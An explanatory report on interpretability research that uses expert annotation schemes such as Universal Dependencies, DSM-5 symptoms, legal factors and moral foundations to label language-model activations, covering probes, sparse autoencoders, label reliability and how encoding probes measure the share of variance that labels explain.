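# Using expert annotation schemes to explain what language models represent

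## Activations, features and expert annotation schemes

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Interpretability research studies the intermediate numbers they compute, and much of it matches patterns in those numbers with concepts that people can name. Some of the names come from category systems that linguists, clinicians, lawyers and moral psychologists built for their own purposes, such as parts of speech, symptoms of depression, fact patterns in lawsuits and types of moral concern. Researchers started with linguistic categories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether syntactic categories and semantic roles could be identified from a network's internal numbers. Researchers have since tried the same with clinical, legal and moral categories.

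### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemma-3-27B-PT, which has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token at each layer. Including the starting list, that is about 339,000 numbers per token.

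In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds to the list and does not replace it. Leaving out some technical detail, Barez and colleagues write the activation at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting list. The attention part of layer $k$, $\text{Attn}_k$, brings in information from other tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what has accumulated at the current token. Each layer reads from and adds to this running total, called the *residual stream*. So the activation for "bank" in "river bank" starts out the same as for any other "bank", but by the middle layers it also contains whatever information attention has brought in from "river". A single activation can therefore hold a word's identity, grammatical role and position, as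 well as the topic of the passage, all added together in the same few thousand numbers.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers take such a sum apart by looking for *directions*. Interpreting the numbers one at a time mostly fails, because individual units tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a score that measures how far the activation points in that direction.

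The simplest recipe for finding a direction is to subtract one average from another. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, fed models short scenarios about a moral concern such as care, fed them contrasting scenarios, and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ for care}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ for the contrast set})$$

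They scaled $v$ to length one and scored new text by its projection $v \cdot h$. A higher score means the activation lies further towards the "care" side.

All this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every concept corresponds to a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The weak version is well supported. Simple linear classifiers succeed for many concepts in many models, and adding a direction to the activations can shift a model's behaviour as predicted. The strong version has counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting dimensions. So when a linear method finds nothing, the concept may be missing, or it may be present in a form the method cannot detect.

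A list of 5,376 numbers allows only 5,376 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more concepts than there are numbers in the list, with some interference between concepts. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it motivates much of the work on learned features.

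### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *decoding probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. To build one for "noun", a researcher runs labelled sentences through the language model, stores the activation of every token, and, without changing the model, fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for nouns and low for everything else. As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have three entries and the fitted probe has weights (1.5, −0.5, 0) and constant −1. If "dog" in "the dog sleeps" has the activation (2, −1, 0.5), its score is 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which the logistic formula converts to a 92% probability of being a noun. If "sleeps" has (0.2, 1, 0.8), its score is −1.2, or 23%, so the probe classifies both words correctly. Because the third weight is 0, the probe gives no information about what the model stores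 in the third entry.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is an *SAE feature*, and $z_i$ is its strength on the current token. Training brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original while limiting the number of active features, either with a penalty on the strengths or by keeping only the $K$ largest. One SAE used in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) has 65,536 features and keeps 100 for each token. An SAE trained on ordinary text might learn one feature that is strong on all common nouns, or it might learn one for animals and another for nouns that follow "the", with none for nouns in general. In either case, the features are only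 numbered directions, so someone still has to work out what, say, feature 790 responds to.

### What an annotation scheme is

The best-documented source of labels for a probe is an *annotation scheme*, a set of categories with written rules that trained people follow to label text. The rules matter more than the category names because they settle cases where two sensible readers would otherwise disagree.

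Universal Dependencies is a community project that annotates the grammar of many languages in one consistent way. Its guideline page *NOUN* reserves that tag for common nouns, while proper nouns and pronouns have their own tags. A noun probe trained on these labels therefore learns from "dog" as a positive example and "Paris" as a negative one, which most people would not guess from the word "noun".

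The psychiatric diagnostic manual DSM-5 lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode, including anhedonia. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) has annotators label statements as anhedonia if they describe diminished interest or pleasure in activities the person once enjoyed. This would include "I used to paint every weekend and now I can't see the point" but not "I never liked painting," which describes no loss of interest. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025) built another such dataset, *ReDSM5*, by having a licensed psychologist label 1,484 Reddit posts sentence by sentence and write a short clinical reason for every label.

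The legal example is CATO, a catalogue of 26 *factors* that legal experts drew from trade-secret disputes. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. Zhang and Ashley point to two that are easy to confuse. Factor F16 applies if the information *could* be learned by taking the product apart, and F25 applies if the defendant actually learned it that way. Both help the defendant, and descriptions of both are likely to use the same words about disassembly and inspection.

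Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Condemning someone for mocking their own team in front of its rivals would fall under loyalty. Psychologists disagree about whether there are several foundations or whether perceived harm underlies them all, so the scheme is also a disputed theory. Part-of-speech tags also depend on disputed theory, but to a lesser extent.

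### The scheme as a hypothesis space

When researchers use such a scheme to study a language model, it serves as a *hypothesis space*, the set of answers the analysis can return. With CATO, the analysis can report only whether, or to what degree, the model represents each of 26 factors. If the model also tracks a pattern of facts that would matter to a judge but is missing from the catalogue, probing for the 26 factors will not reveal it.

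The boundary depends on which scheme and edition a study uses. Recent versions of moral foundations theory split fairness into equality and proportionality, so a study that uses the older five categories cannot discover that a model represents the two separately. The same effect appears in human labels of the depression data. Bao and colleagues started with posts whose sentences experts had already labelled for the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, which is broader than the DSM-5 list. Their psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 of the 1,484 posts. These 392 cannot all be counted as distress that the narrower list misses, because the psychologist also removed noisy labels and the most prominent words in these posts suggest gaming and fandom. Still, Bao and colleagues think some of this content is relevant under the broader criteria.

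Some schemes include a category for content that fits none of the others. In the same dataset, annotators could mark psychologically relevant content outside the nine symptoms as a special case. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026), a study that trains classifiers on these labels, first removes the 82 sentences that carry only this mark. That is reasonable for building a symptom classifier, but it excludes the leftover category from the data given to any model.

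### Labels first or features first

The alternative is to learn the features first and name them afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers can either start with roles and search the network for components that fill them, or start with components and find out what role each has. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the distinction in terms of concepts, which are an input to the first kind of analysis and an output of the second.

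If the concept is known, starting from labels usually works better. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform classifiers that used the raw activations, even when data were scarce or labels noisy. This is roughly what one should expect: the SAE's features are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than it does, and they usually contain less. (Peng and colleagues do note newer results that are kinder to SAEs.)

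The labels-first approach may miss anything that nobody thought to put on the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which they understood only in retrospect. A list of the steps that people use for addition would not have contained it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue more generally that some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. Their evidence comes largely from board games. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert players, and other researchers have extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught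 them to four grandmasters. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They learn from human writing, so their concepts could well overlap more with human ones.

Hewitt and colleagues also worry that people who search for human concepts want to find them, which is a problem even where the overlap is large. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported that a single unit in a network tracked the sentiment of text fairly well, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Readers could easily assume from the name that the unit responds to everything people mean by sentiment and to nothing else, but researchers had shown only a decent correlation.

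Starting from learned features avoids the fixed list, but it has its own ways of missing things:

- The dictionary is incomplete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a test by Gao and colleagues in which an SAE with 16 million features stood in for GPT-4's own activations at one point in the network. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.
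- The features depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger SAEs may learn narrower, composed concepts, and do not simply add those that a smaller SAE lacked. A broad category such as "noun" can end up scattered over many features, none of which matches it.
- The names can be wrong. The usual method is to show a language model the texts on which a feature is strongest and ask what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of such methods, warn that the resulting descriptions are often too broad and vary with the wording of the request. In an early test on the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions predicted a neuron's behaviour with a score of 0.8 or more out of 1. (Those were single neurons, and SAE features are generally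 easier to describe.)

Naming features also brings back human vocabulary, because whoever labels a feature, whether a person or a language model, can only use words they have. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes a careful way to label features. The method splits activations into statistically independent components. An expert then proposes a working label for each component, checks it against examples where the component is strong, middling, near zero or reversed in sign, and records the scale of the pattern. Some components respond to capital letters, some to a token's position, and some to words repeated from much earlier in the text. No clinical or legal scheme has a category for any of these, so a search that began with DSM-5 symptoms would have missed them.

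Many studies combine the two approaches. Zhang and Ashley use factor labels to select SAE features, and Yu and colleagues select the SAE features most closely aligned with their moral directions. In both cases, the SAE learns its features without labels, but the researchers use labels to choose which features to examine.

### What remains to be found out

A probe's success doesn't show how much of the activation its label accounts for. The toy probe above classified both words correctly while ignoring one of the three numbers, and a real probe can succeed using a far smaller fraction of the activation. To measure how much the labels account for, researchers do the reverse and predict the activation from the labels. They then subtract this prediction from the actual activation. Papers call the difference the residual, but this report calls it the *remainder* to avoid confusion with the residual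 stream.

Any borrowed scheme raises three questions. The first is how much of a model's activations it explains. The second is what the rest contains, which could be noise, surface details such as capital letters and word positions, or important concepts that no expert has written down. The third is how reassured people who oversee AI systems should be if they search a model for every concept on an expert list and find nothing alarming, given that the list leaves part of the activations unexplained.

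## Turning an expert scheme into labels

To measure how much of a model's activations a scheme explains, a researcher needs a table in which each row pairs an activation with the labels for the same piece of text. To build it, the researcher chooses a scheme, decides what counts as one piece of text, picks the activation that represents it, and gets people or software to assign the labels. Some of these choices change the result far more than switching language models does.

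### Choosing between rival schemes

Most disciplines have several schemes for the same subject. For emotion, *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) describes Ekman's six basic categories (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and Russell's model, which places every emotion on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from low to high energy. Ekman's scheme labels both contentment and elation as happiness. Russell's separates them by energy, but it puts anger and fear close together because both are unpleasant and high in energy.

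A study's design often determines which scheme it uses. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark of scenes that contrast positive with negative emotions, needed equal numbers of each. Ekman's list has only one positive emotion, and Plutchik's scheme includes surprise and anticipation, which can be either. The benchmark therefore uses ten of the 27 categories in an existing dataset, GoEmotions, because the full list has too many near-synonyms for reliable labelling. These are sensible reasons for the choice, but they are not evidence about which theory of emotion is right.

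Linguists have tested how much the choice of scheme matters by labelling the same sentences under several schemes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, did this for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. In "Mary bought a book", Mary is Arg0 in PropBank, an Agent in VerbNet and a Buyer in FrameNet. Their English data had 5 role labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet. They trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, and let each probe learn how much weight to give each layer.

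All three English probes reached 92–96% accuracy, but they relied on different layers. For the verb's activation, the PropBank probe put most weight on layers also used to predict grammatical relations. The VerbNet and FrameNet probes put more weight on layers that carry information about word identity, which makes sense because both schemes define roles by groups of related verbs. So a researcher with only one scheme's labels would have located this information alongside syntax if the labels came from PropBank, or alongside word meaning if they came from FrameNet.

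Two label sets with the same name can train a probe differently. In the German results, the PropBank probe behaved like the FrameNet one. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the origin of the German PropBank labels, which other researchers had converted semi-automatically from a corpus annotated with FrameNet.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compares Universal Dependencies (UD) with a variant called SUD in 13 languages. The two differ mainly in how they treat function words. In "has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the head of the clause and links it directly to "room". SUD makes "has" the head and links "chased" to "room" through "from". Probes on BERT recovered UD trees more accurately than SUD trees, by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and by over 10 points for Italian and Japanese.

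Much of the gap between the probe's results on UD and SUD may come from its difficulty with tall trees, so the gap is not clear evidence that BERT's internal syntax resembles UD. SUD trees are taller, with more steps between the head of the sentence and its furthest word, and across languages the UD advantage correlated at 0.82 with this difference in height. Parsers trained in the ordinary way on the same data did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% against 89.6%).

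Both studies used small models that are now old. A newer test covers 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained probes to reproduce the number of steps between words in UD trees, then applied them to sentences such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

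In UD, the embedded subject ("him" or "he") is one step from its verb in all three sentence types. But at most layers of every model, the probe's distance was longer in the "expect" sentences than in the "see" sentences, and shorter in the "think" sentences than in the "see" sentences. The differences were about 5–20% of the baseline distance. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but word spacing can't explain the shorter one, because the subject is next to its verb in both "he ate" and "him eat".

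Chen and Chin suggest phase theory as one possible explanation. In this theory, which comes from Chomsky's school, the grammar completes a sentence in chunks. To explain the finding this way, they also have to assume that words inside the same completed chunk have more similar activations. The finding that activations carry distinctions UD distances cannot express is more secure than this explanation, and it means that probing with UD gives a lower bound on the syntax a model encodes.

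### Fixing the unit

Each label applies to a unit of text, such as a word for part-of-speech labels or a sentence for the symptom labels in ReDSM5. If the unit is too small, labellers lack the context they need, and if it is too large, it includes text that the label doesn't fit.

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, labelled a very large unit, the whole online community. They gave each of 28 Reddit communities one symptom profile and compared these profiles with the average embedding of each community's posts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. This method suits their question, which is whether communities with similar symptoms have similar embeddings. But every post in a depression forum gets the same profile, even if it only offers advice, so the labels would be poorly suited to studying individual posts.

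Researchers also have to define what counts as the same word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, and treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items. If they had grouped the two under one dictionary entry, the noun and verb examples could have contained different tokens, and a probe could have told them apart by spelling alone. They also required at least ten occurrences in each class. These rules make for a clean comparison, but they left only 78 items for part of speech from 706,323 words of annotated text, and they excluded the many words that are nearly always nouns.

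### Matching the unit to an activation

Models compute activations for tokens, and a token is often only part of a word. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine ways of getting one activation per word from the activations of its pieces. A probe on multilingual BERT identified the grammatical case of Finnish nouns correctly 33.0% of the time from a word's first piece and 90.7% from its last. Finnish marks case with endings, and the tokenizer splits 67% of Finnish words, compared with 14% of English ones. The last piece was better on nearly every task about word forms, though Arabic case was an exception. For recognising names, the choice made little difference.

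Kuznetsov and Gurevych used the first piece. They attribute their lower German scores to a shortage of training data, but this choice may also have contributed. The case for using the last piece is even stronger in most current language models, because attention runs only backwards and the first piece cannot contain information about later pieces.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) avoid the choice in *Beyond Decodability* by copying a word's labels to each of its pieces. This lets the analysis use every activation, but long words can count several times, and some pieces carry a label that the model could not yet have worked out.

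Passages raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the earlier example of anhedonia, "I used to paint every weekend and now I can't see the point", a left-to-right model's activations up to "weekend" cannot reflect a loss of interest that the sentence has not yet mentioned. Labelling every token "anhedonia" therefore mislabels the early ones. The usual alternatives are to use only the last token's activations or to average the activations over all tokens.

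Whether the last token or an average over tokens works better depends on the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares them by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the truthfulness of answers, the last token gave about 0.96 in three models, and averaging lowered this by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of reviews, averaging was slightly better, though not significantly. Averaging may do no harm there because sentiment is spread through a review. A third method, scoring every token and keeping the highest score, was worse in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.10. The test was slightly unfair to this method because the direction had been fitted only to last tokens.

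The dataset can matter too. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging over the last few tokens often worked as well as using the last token alone on one set of rhetorical questions, but often did worse on another.

Averaging activations over a passage also removes most of the differences between its tokens, which leaves less variation to explain. A passage-level label will therefore usually explain a larger share of the variance in the averaged activations than in the individual ones, even though the model is the same.

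### Yes/no, graded and merged labels

The simplest coding is yes or no. Zhu, Duan and Li point out that their yes/no profiles cannot express severity. The coding also gave all 11 comparison communities, from legal advice to jokes, an identical row of zeros, so the expert profiles largely reflected the split between mental-health forums and everything else (correlation 0.71). For the smaller of their two models before fine-tuning, the match between embeddings and profiles was 0.70 across all communities but 0.54 among the mental-health forums alone. They rightly treat the analysis restricted to mental-health forums as the main one.

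Graded labels keep more information than single categories. Shen and colleagues predicted a speech model's activations from the sounds being spoken, coded either as a probability for every possible sound or as the single most likely sound. The probabilities consistently explained more of the activations. Kuznetsov and Gurevych tried a graded alternative to role names, which rates each participant on 11 properties such as volition and awareness. In "I saw a cat", "I" gets a volition rating of 2. Simple probes could predict several of these properties reasonably well, whereas earlier work had suggested that BERT did not encode them.

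But grades are harder to assign consistently. A linear model also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which labellers may not intend.

Rare categories are a problem under either coding, because a probe cannot learn much from five examples. Researchers can drop them, as Ács and colleagues did with infrequent Finnish cases, or merge them with their neighbours, as some studies do with depressive symptoms. Dropping a category leaves whatever the model represents about it in the remainder. Merging keeps the examples but replaces two possibly different directions with their average, which may explain almost nothing if the two are opposed.

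### Labelling by machine

Expert labellers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use software instead. Shen and colleagues took their syntactic labels from an automatic parser, and a language model labelled the legal corpus described later in this report. Researchers usually audit the results by having experts label a sample without seeing the software's labels.

A plain random sample is a weak way to audit rare labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences express a symptom, and a language model flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the others. It labels 98.9% of all sentences correctly, yet fewer than half of its positive labels are correct. A random audit of 200 sentences would contain about two real cases, too few to reveal the problem. Auditors need to sample flagged and unflagged sentences separately and weight the results by the size of each group.

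Errors in machine labels can also make the result look better than it is. The two trade-secret factors mentioned earlier differ in whether the defendant could have taken the product apart or actually did. If the labelling model marks every mention of disassembly as the second factor, the label partly tracks words about disassembly. The model under study almost certainly represents those words, so the mistake could raise the share of variance that the factor seems to explain.

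### Agreement and the cost of label errors

The standard check on labels is to have two people label the same text independently. Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two clinicians each mark 50 of 1,000 sentences as anhedonia, with 30 sentences marked by both. They agree on 960 sentences, so $p_o$ is 0.96. But chance would give $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is only 0.58. Zhu, Duan and Li report a kappa of 0.81 for their symptom profiles.

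Label errors put a ceiling on what any later analysis can find. To see how low, code a balanced yes/no label as +1 or −1, and let $r$ be its correlation with one of the numbers in the activation. The label then explains $r^2$ of that number's variance. Now flip a random fraction $e$ of the labels. The old label times the new one is +1 with probability $1-e$ and −1 with probability $e$, which averages $1-2e$. The correlation shrinks by this factor, and the share of variance by its square:

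$$\text{measured share} = (1-2e)^2 \times \text{true share}$$

With 10% errors, the factor is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. A label that truly explains 5% of the variance will appear to explain 3.2%, and the missing part will be counted in the remainder, as if the scheme had failed to capture it. Adding labellers reduces this loss, but adding more text with equally noisy labels does not. If three people each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, which leaves 89% of the true share.

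Random errors affect rare labels more. If a label applies to 5% of sentences, flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves about twice as many false positives as true positives, and the measured share falls to about 25% of the true share.

Researchers rarely know $e$, but they can use kappa instead. If two people label a balanced set and each independently gets 10% wrong, they agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64, the same as the factor above. In general, if two labellers make independent random errors at the same rates, the kappa between them equals the fraction of the true share that a study finds when it uses either one's labels. On that assumption, a study using labels from clinicians with a kappa of 0.58 would miss over 40% of what anhedonia explains. But real errors are seldom fully random, and two people trained on the same flawed instructions can have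 a high kappa while making the same mistakes.

### What to document

Before anyone fits a model to a labelled set, its documentation should state:

- the scheme and edition, the written rules, and any conversion from another scheme
- how the texts were chosen
- the unit of labelling, and which token or average represents it
- who or what assigned the labels, and how much context they had (for a language model, also the version and the instructions)
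- the number of examples per label, before and after any dropping or merging
- kappa for each label, the number of examples behind it, and how disagreements were settled
- for machine labels, the audited error rates among positives and negatives separately

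## Measuring how much of the activations the labels explain

Shen and colleagues use an *encoding probe*, a regression that predicts activations from the labels, to measure how much of the activations the labels explain. Neuroscientists use the same kind of regression on brain recordings. For example, the tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* predicts brain responses from WordNet categories, which describe meaning, together with a measure of visual motion.

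### The encoding probe step by step

The researcher starts with a table that pairs each activation with its labels. Each category becomes a column with a 1 where the label applies and a 0 where it doesn't, and graded labels stay as numbers. With $k$ columns $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the probe predicts

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j w_j$$

Here $b$ and $w_j$ are lists of numbers, each as long as the activation. The list $b$ is constant, and $w_j$ is what label $j$ adds to the prediction. If "noun" were the only label, the best prediction would be the average noun activation for any noun, and the average activation of all the other words for any other word.

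Ridge regression chooses $b$ and the $w_j$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_j \|w_j\|^2$$

where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $x$. The second term penalises large weights, which stops the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. Shen and colleagues try nine values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 100,000 and keep the one that predicts best in cross-validation.

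This penalty shrinks the weights of rare labels the most. If a single yes/no label applies to a fraction $p$ of $n$ tokens (its *prevalence*), the penalty multiplies its weight by $np(1-p)/(np(1-p)+\alpha)$. With 100,000 tokens and $\alpha = 100$, a label on half the tokens keeps 99.6% of its weight, but a label on one token in a thousand keeps only about half.

The researcher then tests the probe on text it was not fitted to. Without this step, even meaningless labels would seem to explain something. A hundred columns of random numbers would explain about 10% of the variance of 1,000 training tokens, but on new tokens they would do worse than always predicting the average. Shen and colleagues hold out a random 20% of their data and make sure every speaker appears in both parts, because the probe can't learn a weight for a speaker who is missing from the training data. Holding out whole documents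 is safer for running text, because neighbouring tokens share a topic. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, predict brain recordings from SAE features and hold out six or seven whole stories at a time.

The result is the *unexplained variance*, the residual sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares on the held-out tokens:

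$$\text{UV} = \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The share of variance explained is $1 - \text{UV}$. A UV of 0 means perfect prediction, and a UV of 1 means the labels do no better than guessing the average every time. Although the probe predicts thousands of numbers at once, nothing new happens mathematically. Without the penalty, as *Amalgamations in a hierarchy as a way of variable selection* (2025) notes for the same method in another field, one would get the same answer by running a separate regression for each number and adding up the explained variances.

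### Easy to decode, small in the activation

Shen and colleagues' clearest example uses wav2vec2, a speech model that turns each short slice of audio, called a frame, into 768 numbers at each of 12 layers. At the best layer for each task, decoding probes on the base version reached 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) for speaker identity and 70.3% for phones, the individual speech sounds. These scores are not on a common scale because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so we cannot conclude from them that speaker identity makes up more of the activations than phones do.

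The encoding probe compares groups of features by how much of the activations each explains beyond what the others do. Shen and colleagues first predicted the activations from acoustic measurements (such as pitch and loudness), phone probabilities, speaker identity, syntactic labels and word embeddings together. They then left out one group at a time, refitted the probe and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. At every layer of the base model, leaving out either the acoustic measurements or the phone probabilities raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out speaker identity did.

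The gaps were even larger in versions of the model trained further on one task. In the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, the unexplained variance was close to 1 without the speaker labels and very low with them. Phonetic features explained almost no additional variance, but a probe could decode phones with non-trivial accuracy. The reverse held for a version trained to transcribe speech, where speakers remained decodable but speaker labels explained very little of the variance.

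Leaving out a group also leaves the probe with fewer columns, which could raise the unexplained variance by itself. To check this, Shen and colleagues kept all the columns but shuffled one group's values between frames, so they no longer matched the audio. The results barely changed. Repeating the analysis of the base model with ten other random samples of frames made almost no difference either.

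### Dividing the explained variance between labels

Leaving groups out also makes it possible to separate labels that overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that word identity and syntactic labels together explain 40% of the variance. Without syntax the figure is 34%, and without word identity it is 12%. Then:

- syntax alone adds 40 − 34 = 6 points
- word identity alone adds 40 − 12 = 28 points
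- the remaining 40 − 6 − 28 = 6 points are shared, because either group can explain them
- 60% stays unexplained and goes into the remainder

The shared part arises because the labels occur together in the text. "The" is always a determiner, so anything distinctive about its activations can be attributed to either the word or the category. No regression on these data can determine which. A researcher who tested only syntax would report 12%, twice what syntax adds once the words are known. Shen and colleagues found that syntax still added something beyond word embeddings in the models they tested.

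Ecologists have used this four-part division since the early 1990s to separate the effects of environment and location on which species live where, as *Distinguishing niche and neutral processes* (2014) explains. Oddly, the shared part can be negative. For example, if two labels nearly always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9) but push an activation in opposite directions with equal force, each alone explains only 5% of the resulting variance because the other mostly cancels its effect. Together they explain all of it, so the shared part is 5 + 5 − 100 = −90 percentage points.

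Some researchers prefer a split that leaves no shared part. Guo and colleagues also use Shapley values, which average what a group adds over every order in which the groups can enter. In the example, syntax adds 12 points if it enters first and 6 if it enters second, so it gets 9, and word identity gets 31. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses the product measure, whose parts also add up to the total. These splits are easy to chart, but they don't show how much of a group's credit depends on the rule used to divide it.

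### The size of each group

Comparisons between groups also depend on how many columns each group has. In their analysis of wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues compressed the word embeddings from 100 dimensions to 25, the number of acoustic measurements, by keeping only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The embeddings kept about 57% of their contribution on average, and about 29% when compressed to 10 dimensions. So words appear more important than syntax partly because 100-dimensional embeddings can describe a word in more detail than a handful of grammatical labels can describe its role. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same group across models more than rankings of different groups within one model.

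The shuffling test does not remove this problem, because it shows that a group's contribution comes from its content, and a richer group has more content. Guo and colleagues control for size by comparing their semantic features with random sets of SAE features, matched in one case on the number of features and in another on total variance.

Using a single penalty for all groups is also a problem, because a strength that suits 100 embedding dimensions may not suit 20 grammatical labels. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives each group its own penalty, which can effectively remove a group that predicts nothing. But as *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) points out, a group can still improve predictions on the data used to set the penalties and worsen them on the test data. Subtracting one score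 from another would then give that group a negative contribution.

### Why rare labels explain so little

For a single yes/no label, the share of variance has a simple formula. Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation where the label applies, $\mu_0$ the average where it does not, $D^2 = \|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2$ the squared distance between them, and $V$ the total variance. The overall average is $\mu = p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0$, so the first group's average lies $(1-p)D$ away from it and the second group's lies $pD$ away. The label can predict only which of the two averages applies. The variance it explains is therefore

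$$p \cdot (1-p)^2 D^2 + (1-p) \cdot p^2 D^2 = p(1-p)D^2$$

and its share is

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{p(1-p)\,D^2}{V}$$

Suppose a label applies to 1% of tokens, and the squared distance between the mean activations of tokens with and without it is a quarter of the total variance. The label then explains 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.25%, of the variance. A label with the same squared distance that applied to half of all tokens would explain 6.25%, about 25 times as much, only because it is more common.

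The 1% label may still be almost perfectly decodable. Suppose the activation has 1,000 numbers and its variance is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. The standard deviation along any one direction is then $\sqrt{V/1000}$, or about $0.032\sqrt{V}$. The two averages are $0.5\sqrt{V}$ apart, which is nearly 16 standard deviations. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a classifier with its threshold halfway between the averages will almost never make a mistake. A decoding probe can use only the direction that separates the averages, but the encoding probe's score has the variance of all 1,000 directions in its denominator. Phones can therefore remain decodable even when the speaker explains almost all of the variance in a model's activations.

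Although each label explains only a small share, a hundred such labels would together explain about 25% if every token had exactly one of them. A scheme with many fine categories therefore has an advantage over one with a few rare ones. This matters when comparing parts of speech, which cover every word, with symptoms of depression, which most sentences don't express. When a scheme gives each token one category, the share explained is the sum of $p_c\|\mu_c - \mu\|^2/V$ over the categories $c$. Houghton and colleagues build on averages of this kind to separate what a word contributes from what its word class contributes.

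### A few very large dimensions

The formula above implies that a label on 1% of tokens can explain most of the variance only if those tokens' activations are very far from the rest. This happens in many language models, where a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have values in a few dimensions that are far larger than all the others. Researchers call these values *massive activations*. Models use them to make a token attract attention from other tokens regardless of its meaning.

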